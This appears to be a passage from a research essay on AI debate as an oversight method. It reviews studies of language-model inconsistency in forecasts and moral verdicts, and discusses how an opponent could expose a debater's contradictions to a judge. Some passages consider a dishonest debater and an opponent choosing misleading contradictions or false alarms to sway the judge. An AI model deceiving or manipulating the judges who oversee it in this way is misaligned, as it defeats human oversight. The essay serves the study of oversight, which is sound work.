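In the other legal experiment, a smaller model predicted whether each of 500 cases involved a human rights violation. Its verdicts rarely changed when the researchers reworded a random fact from the case. But when they reworded the fact the model had given the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. They needed access to the model's internal workings to identify that fact.

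### The profit a bettor could guarantee

Each of these checks has its own scale, so a score of 0.2 on one doesn't mean the same as 0.2 on another. The negation score also measures only how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 therefore get the same score as 0.89 and 0.01, although a probability of 0.01 is a much more confident claim.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures every violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election, and will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket on either party that pays $1 if that party wins. A bettor who sells the forecaster one ticket on each party receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Philosophers call such a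 set of bets a Dutch book.

If the prices never changed, the bettor could make unlimited profit by repeating the same bets. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which betting on a claim changes its price. A bettor who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the claim is true, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it is false. The arbitrage score is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee.

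Suppose the forecaster gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b. The bettor moves the price of the claim to p and the price of its negation to 1 − p, so that the two agree. The combined profit is

- 2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the claim is true
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if the claim is false.

A higher p raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest when the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the score:

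V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the two square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and √0.3 ≈ 0.548, which add up to about 0.995, and −2 ln 0.995 is about 0.01. The bettor moves the probability of the claim to about 0.45 and that of its negation to 0.55. If the market is scaled in dollars, the bettor earns about one cent whether the claim is true or false.

The score gives little weight to small random differences between answers and a lot to contradictions involving near-certainty. Consistent answers such as 0.5 and 0.5 score zero, and 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.057, more than five times as much as 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues treat a score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

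They applied this measure to ten rules, including the rule that two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A language model combined ordinary forecasting questions into related sets, and a model then checked the sets and removed those that lacked the intended logical structure. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the rewording checks and 24% of the checks on two events happening together.

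A forecaster that knew nothing could pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to every question. The bettor's new prices are consistent but may be further from the truth than one of the originals. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), for example, forcing a model to give two paraphrases the same probability lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%.

### Tests on newer models

Models released since then still give contradictory answers, although the contradictions are small in the best ones. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They divided a stock's possible returns the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. This made 14 questions for each of 100 stock-date pairs, and they asked each question in a separate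 session.

They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee from all 14 answers together. In one set of answers, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave 81.67% to the range that covered both. A bettor could split a dollar equally between bets on the two smaller ranges and a bet against the combined one, and be guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents.

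The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The first is equivalent to giving a claim and its negation probabilities of 50% and 50.4%, and the second to giving them 50% and 90%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more consistent than the newer proprietary models. These figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4 or o1-mini because the questions and scoring are different.

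Trivial additions to a question made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning had an effect, and a note that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of the contradictions. The inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single message.

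In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same difference with questions about politics, technology and other current events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 on three rules, with ten sets of questions for each rule. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 sets.

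This is a strong reason to question separate copies, since a judge who asks everything in one conversation will miss most of the contradictions. But these models had no incentive to deceive. Filbry and colleagues suggest that they had no lasting set of beliefs to draw on from one chat to the next. An honest debater could fail a consistency check for the same reason.

The copies also have to be of the same debater. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) first corrected each model's probabilities so that they were consistent, then built sets of answers by taking each answer from a randomly chosen model. Any inconsistency in a set therefore came from disagreement between models. With a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 97.8% of the sets were inconsistent. This was slightly more than the 94% for a panel of less capable models, though the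 average violation was 39% smaller.

When Kotawala took all the answers from separate runs of a single model, between 22% and 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the rule. An opponent who mixed answers from a debater's old and new versions could therefore present a difference between the versions as a contradiction.

### The opponent as searcher, the judge as checker

In a debate, the opponent can search for rule violations, as the search program does in the chess experiment. The opponent writes a set of related questions, asks them of separate copies of the debater, and shows the judge any set of answers that breaks a rule. The judge then checks that the questions are related as the opponent claims (P) and that the answers are incompatible (Q).

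Suppose the debate is about whether a school should expel a student for cheating in an exam. One copy of the debater says it should. The opponent asks another copy about the same case, except that the student also stole the exam paper from a teacher's desk, and this copy recommends a short suspension. Even if the judge doesn't know the right punishment, it can confirm that the second case is the same as the first except for an added offense, and that the debater recommended a lighter punishment for it. The bail experiment has the same structure.

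Unlike a fixed list of tests, the opponent gains by finding a violation, and if it is a copy of the same model, it may be able to predict which questions the debater will answer badly. It can also start from a pair of cases that produced slightly different verdicts and keep changing the details until the difference is large, as the search program did with chess boards. Paleka and colleagues propose a similar method for training, in which an adversarial agent writes checks that it predicts the forecaster will fail.

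With a fixed list of checks, errors can also shift elsewhere. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced its arbitrage violations on the checks from Paleka and colleagues by 15% overall, but increased violations of the negation check by 46%.

An opponent that can ask enough questions will probably find a contradiction in any debater, honest or not. Leela plays better than any person, yet under random sampling its rating changed by more than 0.75 on about one board in 10,000. At that rate, 50,000 attempts would produce about five severe failures. If a single violation decided the debate, the winner could simply be the debater that was better at searching for contradictions.

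The judge could instead let each debater ask the other the same number of questions, then compare the worst violation each one finds. The arbitrage score would help by separating serious contradictions from trivial ones, but only if the answers are probabilities. To learn how often a debater contradicts itself, the judge would need a random sample of questions, because the opponent shows only the contradictions it found.

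The opponent also has an incentive to present false alarms. In the metamorphic tests, 38% of the violations that people checked were not real faults, even though nobody had chosen them to mislead. A debater would choose the pair of cases that looked most contradictory to the judge. The judge therefore has to check P at least as carefully as Q. In a moral dispute, P is often a claim that two long descriptions differ in only one respect.

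### When the answers are moral verdicts

Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. A chess position has a correct evaluation under perfect play, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. If some moral questions have no correct answer, a violation can't prove that one of the debater's answers is false, but it can still show that the debater can't defend all its answers together. That may be enough reason for a judge to trust the debater less.

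Most moral answers are verdicts such as "wrong" or "permissible", and the rules of probability don't automatically apply to them. The chance of rain and the chance of no rain must add up to 100%. But a debater can say that it is permissible to tell a friend about an affair, and also that it is permissible not to tell, without contradiction. The negation of "it is permissible to tell" is "it is not permissible to tell", so an opponent who treated the debater's two answers as a claim and its negation would be wrong to call them inconsistent.

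A contradiction between two verdicts also has no obvious size, so a judge could ask for probabilities instead. If a debater gave 50% to "eating meat is wrong" and 60% to "eating meat is not wrong", its arbitrage score would be about 0.01. The score depends only on the probabilities and the logical relation between the claims, so it can be calculated even though no event will ever settle a bet on either claim. Andrews and Sarkar calculated their scores for stock returns up to ten years ahead.

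A debater that calls an act "70% wrong" might be 70% confident that the act is wrong, or certain that it is a fairly serious wrong. The arbitrage score makes sense only if the number is a degree of confidence.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends a method from economics for testing choices without using probabilities. It checks whether one stable ranking of the options could explain a set of spending decisions. Suppose a debater advises a charity on how to spend $10,000. When repairing a school costs $1,000 and repairing a clinic costs $2,000, the debater recommends repairing two schools and four clinics. When the costs are reversed, it recommends four schools and two clinics. Each time, the charity could have had the other combination for $8,000 and kept $2,000 for further repairs. No ranking on which more repairs are better can explain both decisions.

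Choices of this kind are mathematically guaranteed to pass the test if and only if some stable ranking explains them. If they pass, no other test of the same decisions could show that there is no such ranking. Andrews mentions that researchers have applied the method to the moral preferences of language models and found that the results vary between models. But passing is not evidence that the ranking is a good one. Andrews writes that even when a model passes the most demanding version, which covers both beliefs and goals, "both could be terrible". Andrews also suggests testing a model in one role at a time, because it is unclear whether a model asked to speak as a doctor and then as a judge should give matching answers.

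The biggest problem with applying consistency checks to moral disputes is that people may not agree on the consistency rules. Everyone who understands chess accepts that rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but moral rules are often part of the dispute. For example, one rule might be that if it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five, the method makes no difference. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will accept this rule, but someone who thinks it is worse to push a person in front of a train than to divert the train toward them will not. A debater that breaks the rule may simply reject it, and a judge who penalized the debater would then be taking a side in the moral dispute.

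The judge could enforce only rules that nearly every moral view accepts, such as not calling the same act both permissible and wrong. This preserves soundness, but many bad arguments would pass. Or the debaters could agree on a longer list of rules before either answers any questions, so that neither can choose rules to suit the answers. A debater that expects to break a rule could still refuse to accept it, and the judge would have to decide whether the refusal was principled.

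The debater could challenge even the rule in the cheating example by arguing that the theft shows how desperate the student was, and that desperation calls for a lighter punishment. If the judge accepts this as a relevant difference, the rule no longer applies to the two cases.

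## Rewording and reframing a moral question

The simplest consistency check on a moral answer is to ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. The hard part is deciding whether the two versions describe the same case, which can itself be a moral question.

### Building the check

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* shows how to build the check on a large scale. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each post in several ways. Some rewrites changed only surface details, such as by dropping a sentence or changing the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

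Next, two people read 100 of the rewrites. Both agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed every check, including one for whether the text still sounded natural. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged each version separately.

Finally, the researchers asked the original question three times, because models sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same. GPT-4.1 gave differing answers on 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek on 13.4%. On average, surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and changes in point of view changed 24.3%. The researchers therefore attributed most of the effect of surface edits to random variation, but not the effect of changing the point of view.

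This comparison slightly favors the models, because a post counts as noisy if any of three answers differs, while a flip compares just one new answer with the usual one. If a model gives an unusual answer 10% of the time, three answers will disagree 27% of the time, but a single new answer will differ from the usual one only 10% of the time. Surface edits therefore probably had some effect.

In a debate, the opponent could ask the debater each version of the question ten times. If the debater answers "wrong" nine times to the first wording and eight times to the second, the judge has learned nothing about whether the wording matters. If it answers "wrong" nine times to the first and once to the second, the wording almost certainly made a difference.

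### Plain rewordings

Recent models rarely change their verdicts when only the wording changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) 100 moral scenarios, including ten that came in two wordings. Each model answered in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, where it reasons before answering. In both modes, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings for at least nine of the ten.

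Thinking did not improve these scores. Claude and DeepSeek each fell from ten to nine, and the others stayed the same. But with only ten pairs, each drop is a single flip, and the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The models also did very different amounts of thinking, from an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

These scores seem inconsistent with the experiments by Carro and colleagues, who dropped more than half of their questions because models changed their stance when the questions were paraphrased. Part of the difference arises because the researchers dropped a question if even one of four models changed its stance. If each model did so on a tenth of the questions, independently of the others, they would have dropped about a third of the questions.

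The format of a question can matter more than its wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed when models had to give their explanation before the verdict instead of after. An opponent who changes both the format and the wording can't tell which one changed the verdict.

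### Answering "no" to opposite questions

404 Media gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Language models often answer "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which the wording of a moral question affected the advice models gave. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models leaned toward "no" even when "yes" to the opposite question would have meant the same thing. They also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, people's answers stayed fairly stable but the models showed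 both biases again. The biases may come from chatbot training, since a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had them and the version without that training did not.

A model asked whether it approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it might answer "no" to both questions. It might do so because it favors the word "no", because of where "no" appears in the prompt, or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by asking ten models both questions about 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials.

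Let d be how often a model supports the action when this requires answering "yes", minus how often it supports it when this requires answering "no". A model that ignores the wording has d = 0, and a model that always says "no" has d = −1. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂), then calculated:

- word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

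For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was about −0.49, so the word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21. The model avoided "yes", especially when it came first.

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass this test, with d₁ at only −0.08. But Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their meaning and order. Without reasoning, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether it was to approve or oppose the action. This effect was 0.42 on the same scale and fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning effort tested.

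The simplest remedy is to let the model say in its own words what it would do. When Huang tried this, 97.5% of about 23,000 answers committed to one course of action. Two AI judges from different companies never disagreed about which side a committed answer took. The decisions also largely agreed with separate ratings the models had given each option. An opponent in a debate could avoid many false alarms by letting the debater answer this way.

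### Choosing inaction both times

The models' preference for inaction is an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured it with pairs of questions about the same two outcomes. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend knows how to euthanize it. The first question is whether you will tell the friend, who is waiting for your word, to do it. The second is whether you will stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version but lets it die quickly in the second.

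Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas and kept 218 on which an AI model favored opposite outcomes when playing philosophers of five schools. Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the pairs. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. The rate for five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%.

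A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the first eight models, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, and those answers also favor opposite outcomes. When both kinds of conflict are counted, the 13 models contradicted themselves on 15% to 56% of pairs.

In every pair, however, inaction means answering "no", so a model that merely prefers the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested leaned toward "no" whether that answer signaled agreement or disagreement. The rates that Lee and colleagues report may therefore reflect both omission bias and a preference for "no".

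Across the eight models, asking for a general moral principle before the answer lowered the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 21%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 14%. Asking the model to answer, argue for the opposite and answer again raised the rate to 40%. An opponent could use instructions like these to make the same debater look more inconsistent.

### Rewordings that argue for a side

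In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report the highest contradiction rate, up to 78%. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three questions that stressed duties, three that stressed consequences and three that stressed character. Three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered them. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The team then checked each pair of answers within a group of three for contradictions.

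The 78% figure comes from a single scenario, in which seven of the nine pairs conflicted when the questions were about duties. Across all scenarios and groups, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

In the 78% scenario, you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. One question describes the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth. Another says that telling her the truth would put rigid adherence to a rule above your duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first question and to telling the truth in the second, so they are closer to opposing arguments than to two wordings of one question.

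The scoring also produced at least one likely false alarm. Llama said that the answer to the first question depends on motives and consequences, and that the answer to the second depends on weighing honesty against the mother's need for protection. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as conflicting because the conditions differ, but someone could easily believe both.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared slanted retellings with plain paraphrases, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In moral dilemmas, paraphrases changed 12% to 14% of the models' choices, while retellings that stressed the values behind the option the model rejected changed 33% to 43%. For example, a retelling could change "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues treat such retellings as leaving the facts unchanged, but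 in a debate about censorship, the two sides may be disputing whether the post is harmful.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Models | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madur | Wording | Five frontier models | 0–10% |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | Minor details | Four large models from 2024–25 | 7.5% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Wording | Three small models | 12–14% |
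| Nokhiz and colleagues | The moral consideration stressed | Three small models | 18% (78% at most) |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | Point of view | Four large models from 2024–25 | 24.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Values stressed | Three small models | 33–43% |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether an outcome requires action | 13 models of various sizes | 15–56% |

Results differ mostly because the researchers changed different things. Verdicts usually stay the same when only the wording changes, but they often change when the new version stresses a different value or reverses what happens by default. Small models also tend to be less consistent than large ones.

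The choice of cases also affects the rate of double "no" answers. When Lee and colleagues drew pairs at random instead of choosing contested ones, the average rate in the first eight models fell from 30% to 17%.

Finally, finer scoring finds more conflicts. The Reddit study allowed five verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault". In 42% of the cases where the model changed its verdict, it changed how it divided the blame but not whether the narrator deserved any. A yes-or-no test of the narrator's fault would have missed these changes, while a translation into logic can turn a slight change of emphasis into a contradiction.

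### When a new frame makes a new case

Moral theories disagree about which changes matter. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, it makes no difference whether the deer dies because you asked your friend to kill it or because you didn't stop them. Many people, though, think doing harm is worse than allowing it. They could answer "no" to both questions without contradiction, because they would not order a killing but see no duty to prevent one. The friend's role also changes, from waiting for instructions in one version to having already decided in the other.

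The same distinction is a poor excuse for inconsistency in another pair from Lee and colleagues. You have promised to repay a relative. In one version, you have not started the repayment and are asked whether to start it. In the other, you have scheduled a transfer for tomorrow and are asked whether to cancel it. Answering "no" to both means breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second, although the promise is equally binding in both.

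Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a bias always requires a choice of values. If a self-driving car can either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one, neither option is neutral. A judge who penalizes every preference for inaction is not neutral either.

Huang treats approving of an act and opposing it as opposites, but someone who thinks the act is permissible and regrettable may do neither. That person can reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether they approve and when asked whether they oppose it, although answering "yes" to both questions would be much harder to defend.

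Changing the narrator can also change the evidence. People's accounts of their own quarrels are often one-sided, and a careful reader allows for this, but the same account in the third person looks like a neutral report. In one of the Reddit posts, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea when caffeine makes her anxious. After the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The events hadn't changed, but he now seemed less willing to consider that he might be wrong, which some people would hold against him.

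As with other disputed rules, the debater can commit in advance. Before asking about the deer, the opponent could ask a copy of the debater whether causing a death is morally different from allowing one. If the copy says no, the debater can't use this distinction to excuse its answers. If it says yes, the judge should accept the excuse for now, and the opponent can test whether the debater draws the same distinction in other cases.

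### What the judge can conclude

If a flip persists over repeated questioning and nothing morally relevant has changed, at least one verdict depended on something other than the case. Often the debater has no firm view. In the Reddit study, content changes flipped 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other person. Huang likewise found that wording made the most difference when a model rated the two options almost equally. An honest debater may flip on a close question, and debates are mostly about close questions. But if a debater flips after telling the judge the answer is obvious, the judge has good reason to discount its confidence.

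None of the models in these tests was defending an assigned side. A debater assigned to defend the lie to the dying mother will probably defend it however the opponent words the question, so the check may expose few inconsistencies. It would expose more if the opponent asked before the debaters received their sides, or asked about the reasons for a verdict instead of the verdict.

Training can also improve stability without improving judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself to judge them. Afterwards, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented the same conflict from each side's point of view, the model still sided with both narrators 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%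 before training. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. An opponent who tested only the order of the options would have wrongly concluded that training had improved the model's judgment.

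## Comparing verdicts on related moral cases

An opponent who compares related cases changes the case on purpose, instead of only rewording the question, and asks whether the change justifies a different verdict. This check depends on the principle that like cases deserve like verdicts. If it is wrong to lie to one customer about a car's brakes, it is wrong to lie to the next one too, unless the cases differ in a relevant way.

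### When two verdicts contradict each other

Suppose a debater calls act X permissible and act Y wrong. The verdicts concern different acts, so they don't contradict each other by themselves. We get a contradiction only if we add two more claims:

- No relevant difference separates X from Y.
- Acts with no relevant difference between them deserve the same verdict.

Hardly anyone disputes the second claim, so the argument is nearly always about the first, which is itself a moral claim.

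Philosophers usually accept a version of the principle that avoids this problem, which is that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls this supervenience and describes it as common ground between rival theories. But any two real cases differ in something, if only the date, so a debater could give any verdicts it liked without breaking this rule. To catch an inconsistent debater, the judge also needs a view about which differences matter morally.

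The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call the comparison of such cases moral consistency reasoning. In one of their examples, a Norwegian family is sheltering Jan, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decides to hand him over, because the Nazis will kill her family if they find him. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She can't find a relevant difference between the two cases and changes her mind about Jan.

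The comparison did not settle which verdict she should change. She could have concluded that the family in Oslo should hand over Marius, but she kept the verdict she was surer of. In a debate, the judge decides which verdict is harder to give up, so the result depends on the judge's existing convictions.

It is unclear how often people reason this way. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a critique of Campbell and Kumar's theory, found that their evidence consists of three papers on the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one experiment, people judged two ways of causing one death to save five people, pushing someone to their death and flipping a switch. They were more likely to judge the two equally when they read about the pushing first. Reading the cases in this order moved the average rating of the switch case by only half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect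 has other explanations. Even professional philosophers are prone to such order effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. An opponent who chooses which case the judge hears first may therefore influence whether the two cases seem alike.

### A debate about a drowning child

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it is wrong to spend $5,000 on a vacation when giving the same money to a charity would save a child's life. One debater, the advocate, says the vacation is permissible. The opponent responds with a case that the philosopher Peter Singer introduced in 1972. You walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You can easily wade in and save the child, but you will ruin your clothes. The opponent adds an expensive watch, so that the rescue also costs $5,000. A separate copy of the advocate says it would be wrong to walk on.

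The advocate now has three options.

The advocate can withdraw its verdict and agree that the vacation is wrong. The opponent then wins, but has shown only that the advocate could not defend both verdicts. The vacation may still be permissible for a reason the advocate failed to think of.

The debater can remove the contradiction by accepting that you may let the child drown to save your watch. Most judges would be appalled and vote for the opponent, but they would be relying on their own conviction about the pond case.

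The advocate can instead name a relevant difference between the cases. It might say that the child in the pond is nearby, while the child the charity would save is far away. This adds the claim that distance weakens the duty to rescue, which applies to other cases too. The opponent can test that claim by changing only the distance. Suppose you are watching a live video of a child drowning in a pond on another continent, and you can drain the pond from your phone for $5,000. If the advocate says you must pay, distance alone can't explain its first two verdicts. Otherwise, it has another unwelcome result to defend.

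The advocate might then argue that only you can save the child in the pond, whereas millions of people could give to the charity. Singer anticipated this argument. If ten other adults were standing around the pond doing nothing, few people would say that you may walk on.

A third difference holds up better. One rescue ends the emergency at the pond, but after a donation there is always another child to save. To test this, the opponent supposes that a child falls into the pond every day and that each rescue costs you $5,000. Many people would say that at some point you may stop. If the advocate agrees, the difference survives the test but doesn't fully support its original answer, because someone who may stop after many rescues must still make the first few. The advocate can now defend the vacation only for people who have already given a lot. This position is narrower and more plausible,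 which is probably the best outcome of such an exchange.

The advocate might also insist that there is a difference but fail to name it. Unger (1996) contrasts two attitudes to such a conviction. Preservationists think our reactions to particular cases generally reflect our real values, so they treat a strong difference in reaction as evidence of a relevant difference, even if nobody has found it yet. Liberationists think many of these reactions are distorted, so they treat the lack of an explanation as a reason to give one of them up. A judge who counts every unexplained difference in verdicts as a violation sides with the liberationists, and will sometimes penalize an honest debater who is right but can't say why.

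### Features that work differently in different cases

The opponent's tests rely on the assumption that if distance makes no difference in the pond case, it makes no difference to charity either. The philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked this assumption in 1988. His main target was an argument by James Rachels, which Brown (2020) retells in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. One man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

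According to Kagan, this doesn't follow, because a feature can affect one case and not another. Brown gives an example based on Kant, who thought that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person has it. We can put invented numbers on this view:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Vicious person | −8 | −5 | −3 |

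Someone who compared only the first pair would conclude that happiness always adds value.

Kagan blamed arguments like Rachels's on the assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Brown replies that the mistake is instead in how the values are added. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, the value of "X and X" would be twice the value of X. But "X and X" is just X, so everything would have a value of zero. Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of X only the value of what Y contributes beyond X. This rule is compatible with Kant's view, so even someone who thinks values add up can't assume that a feature has the same effect in every case.

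In the pond debate, the advocate could say that distance and the presence of other helpers matter only in combination. The opponent can then put both into one case. But each further feature the advocate adds makes the test case more like the charity case, where the advocate has already said that you may keep your money. Eventually the two cases are the same, so there is no second verdict to compare.

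Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further than Kagan. Particularists doubt that morality depends on general principles. Dancy argues that any feature that counts in favor of an act in one case could count against an act in another, or not count at all. For example, a remark's humor is usually a reason to make it, but might be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, explains that this view threatens what Dancy calls a switching argument, in which we decide that a feature such as promise-breaking makes an act worse in one case, then assume it does the same in the next.

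Even if Dancy is right, cases that are alike still deserve the same verdict. The remark's offensiveness is a relevant difference. But it would be harder to tell whether two cases are alike, because any detail could change the effect of any other.

Dancy's critics reply that features can vary in their effects and still follow rules. Kant, for example, states exactly when happiness counts for and against. Cullity and Holton (2018), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weaker form of particularism, in which some features vary in their effects and others always count the same way. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, makes the more basic objection that if we could not state any rule for how reasons combine into a verdict, it is hard to see what it means to say that something counts in favor of an act.

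A judge doesn't need to settle this dispute to run a debate. Dancy allows that some features have a default effect. If pain is bad in some case, this needs no further explanation, but if it isn't bad, something must explain why. The judge could apply the same standard to the debaters. A debater that says breaking a promise doesn't count against an act would have to say what cancels its usual effect, and the opponent could look for another case with the same feature to see whether it cancels the effect there too. A strict particularist could still answer that it does so only in the original case, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe that.

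### When no position keeps every conviction

Sometimes an honest debater has no good option. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that certain plausible conditions can't all be true. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems* gives a short proof of the second.

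Rate every life with a whole number. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher level is better.
- **Dominance Addition:** If we raise a group of equally well-off people to a higher level and add any number of people with lives above 0, the result is at least as good as before.
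- **Inequality Aversion:** For any three levels x > y > z and any number m of people at x, there is some number C such that putting all m + C people at y is at least as good as having m people at x and C people at z.

Thomas also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if outcome A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Now start with a million people at level 100.

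1. Raise them all to 101 and add C people at level 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good as the start.
2. Move everyone to level 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as step 1 if C is large enough.
3. Raise everyone to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better than step 2.

It follows that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a million people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. If we could add up welfare, C would have to be 99 million, but the proof requires only that some number is large enough. We could also start with ten billion people instead of a million.

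Suppose the judge accepts all three conditions and rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. The opponent asks separate copies of an honest debater about each of these four claims. If the copies agree with the judge every time, the debater has contradicted itself. If they disagree with the judge about any claim, the debater has to defend a position the judge finds implausible.

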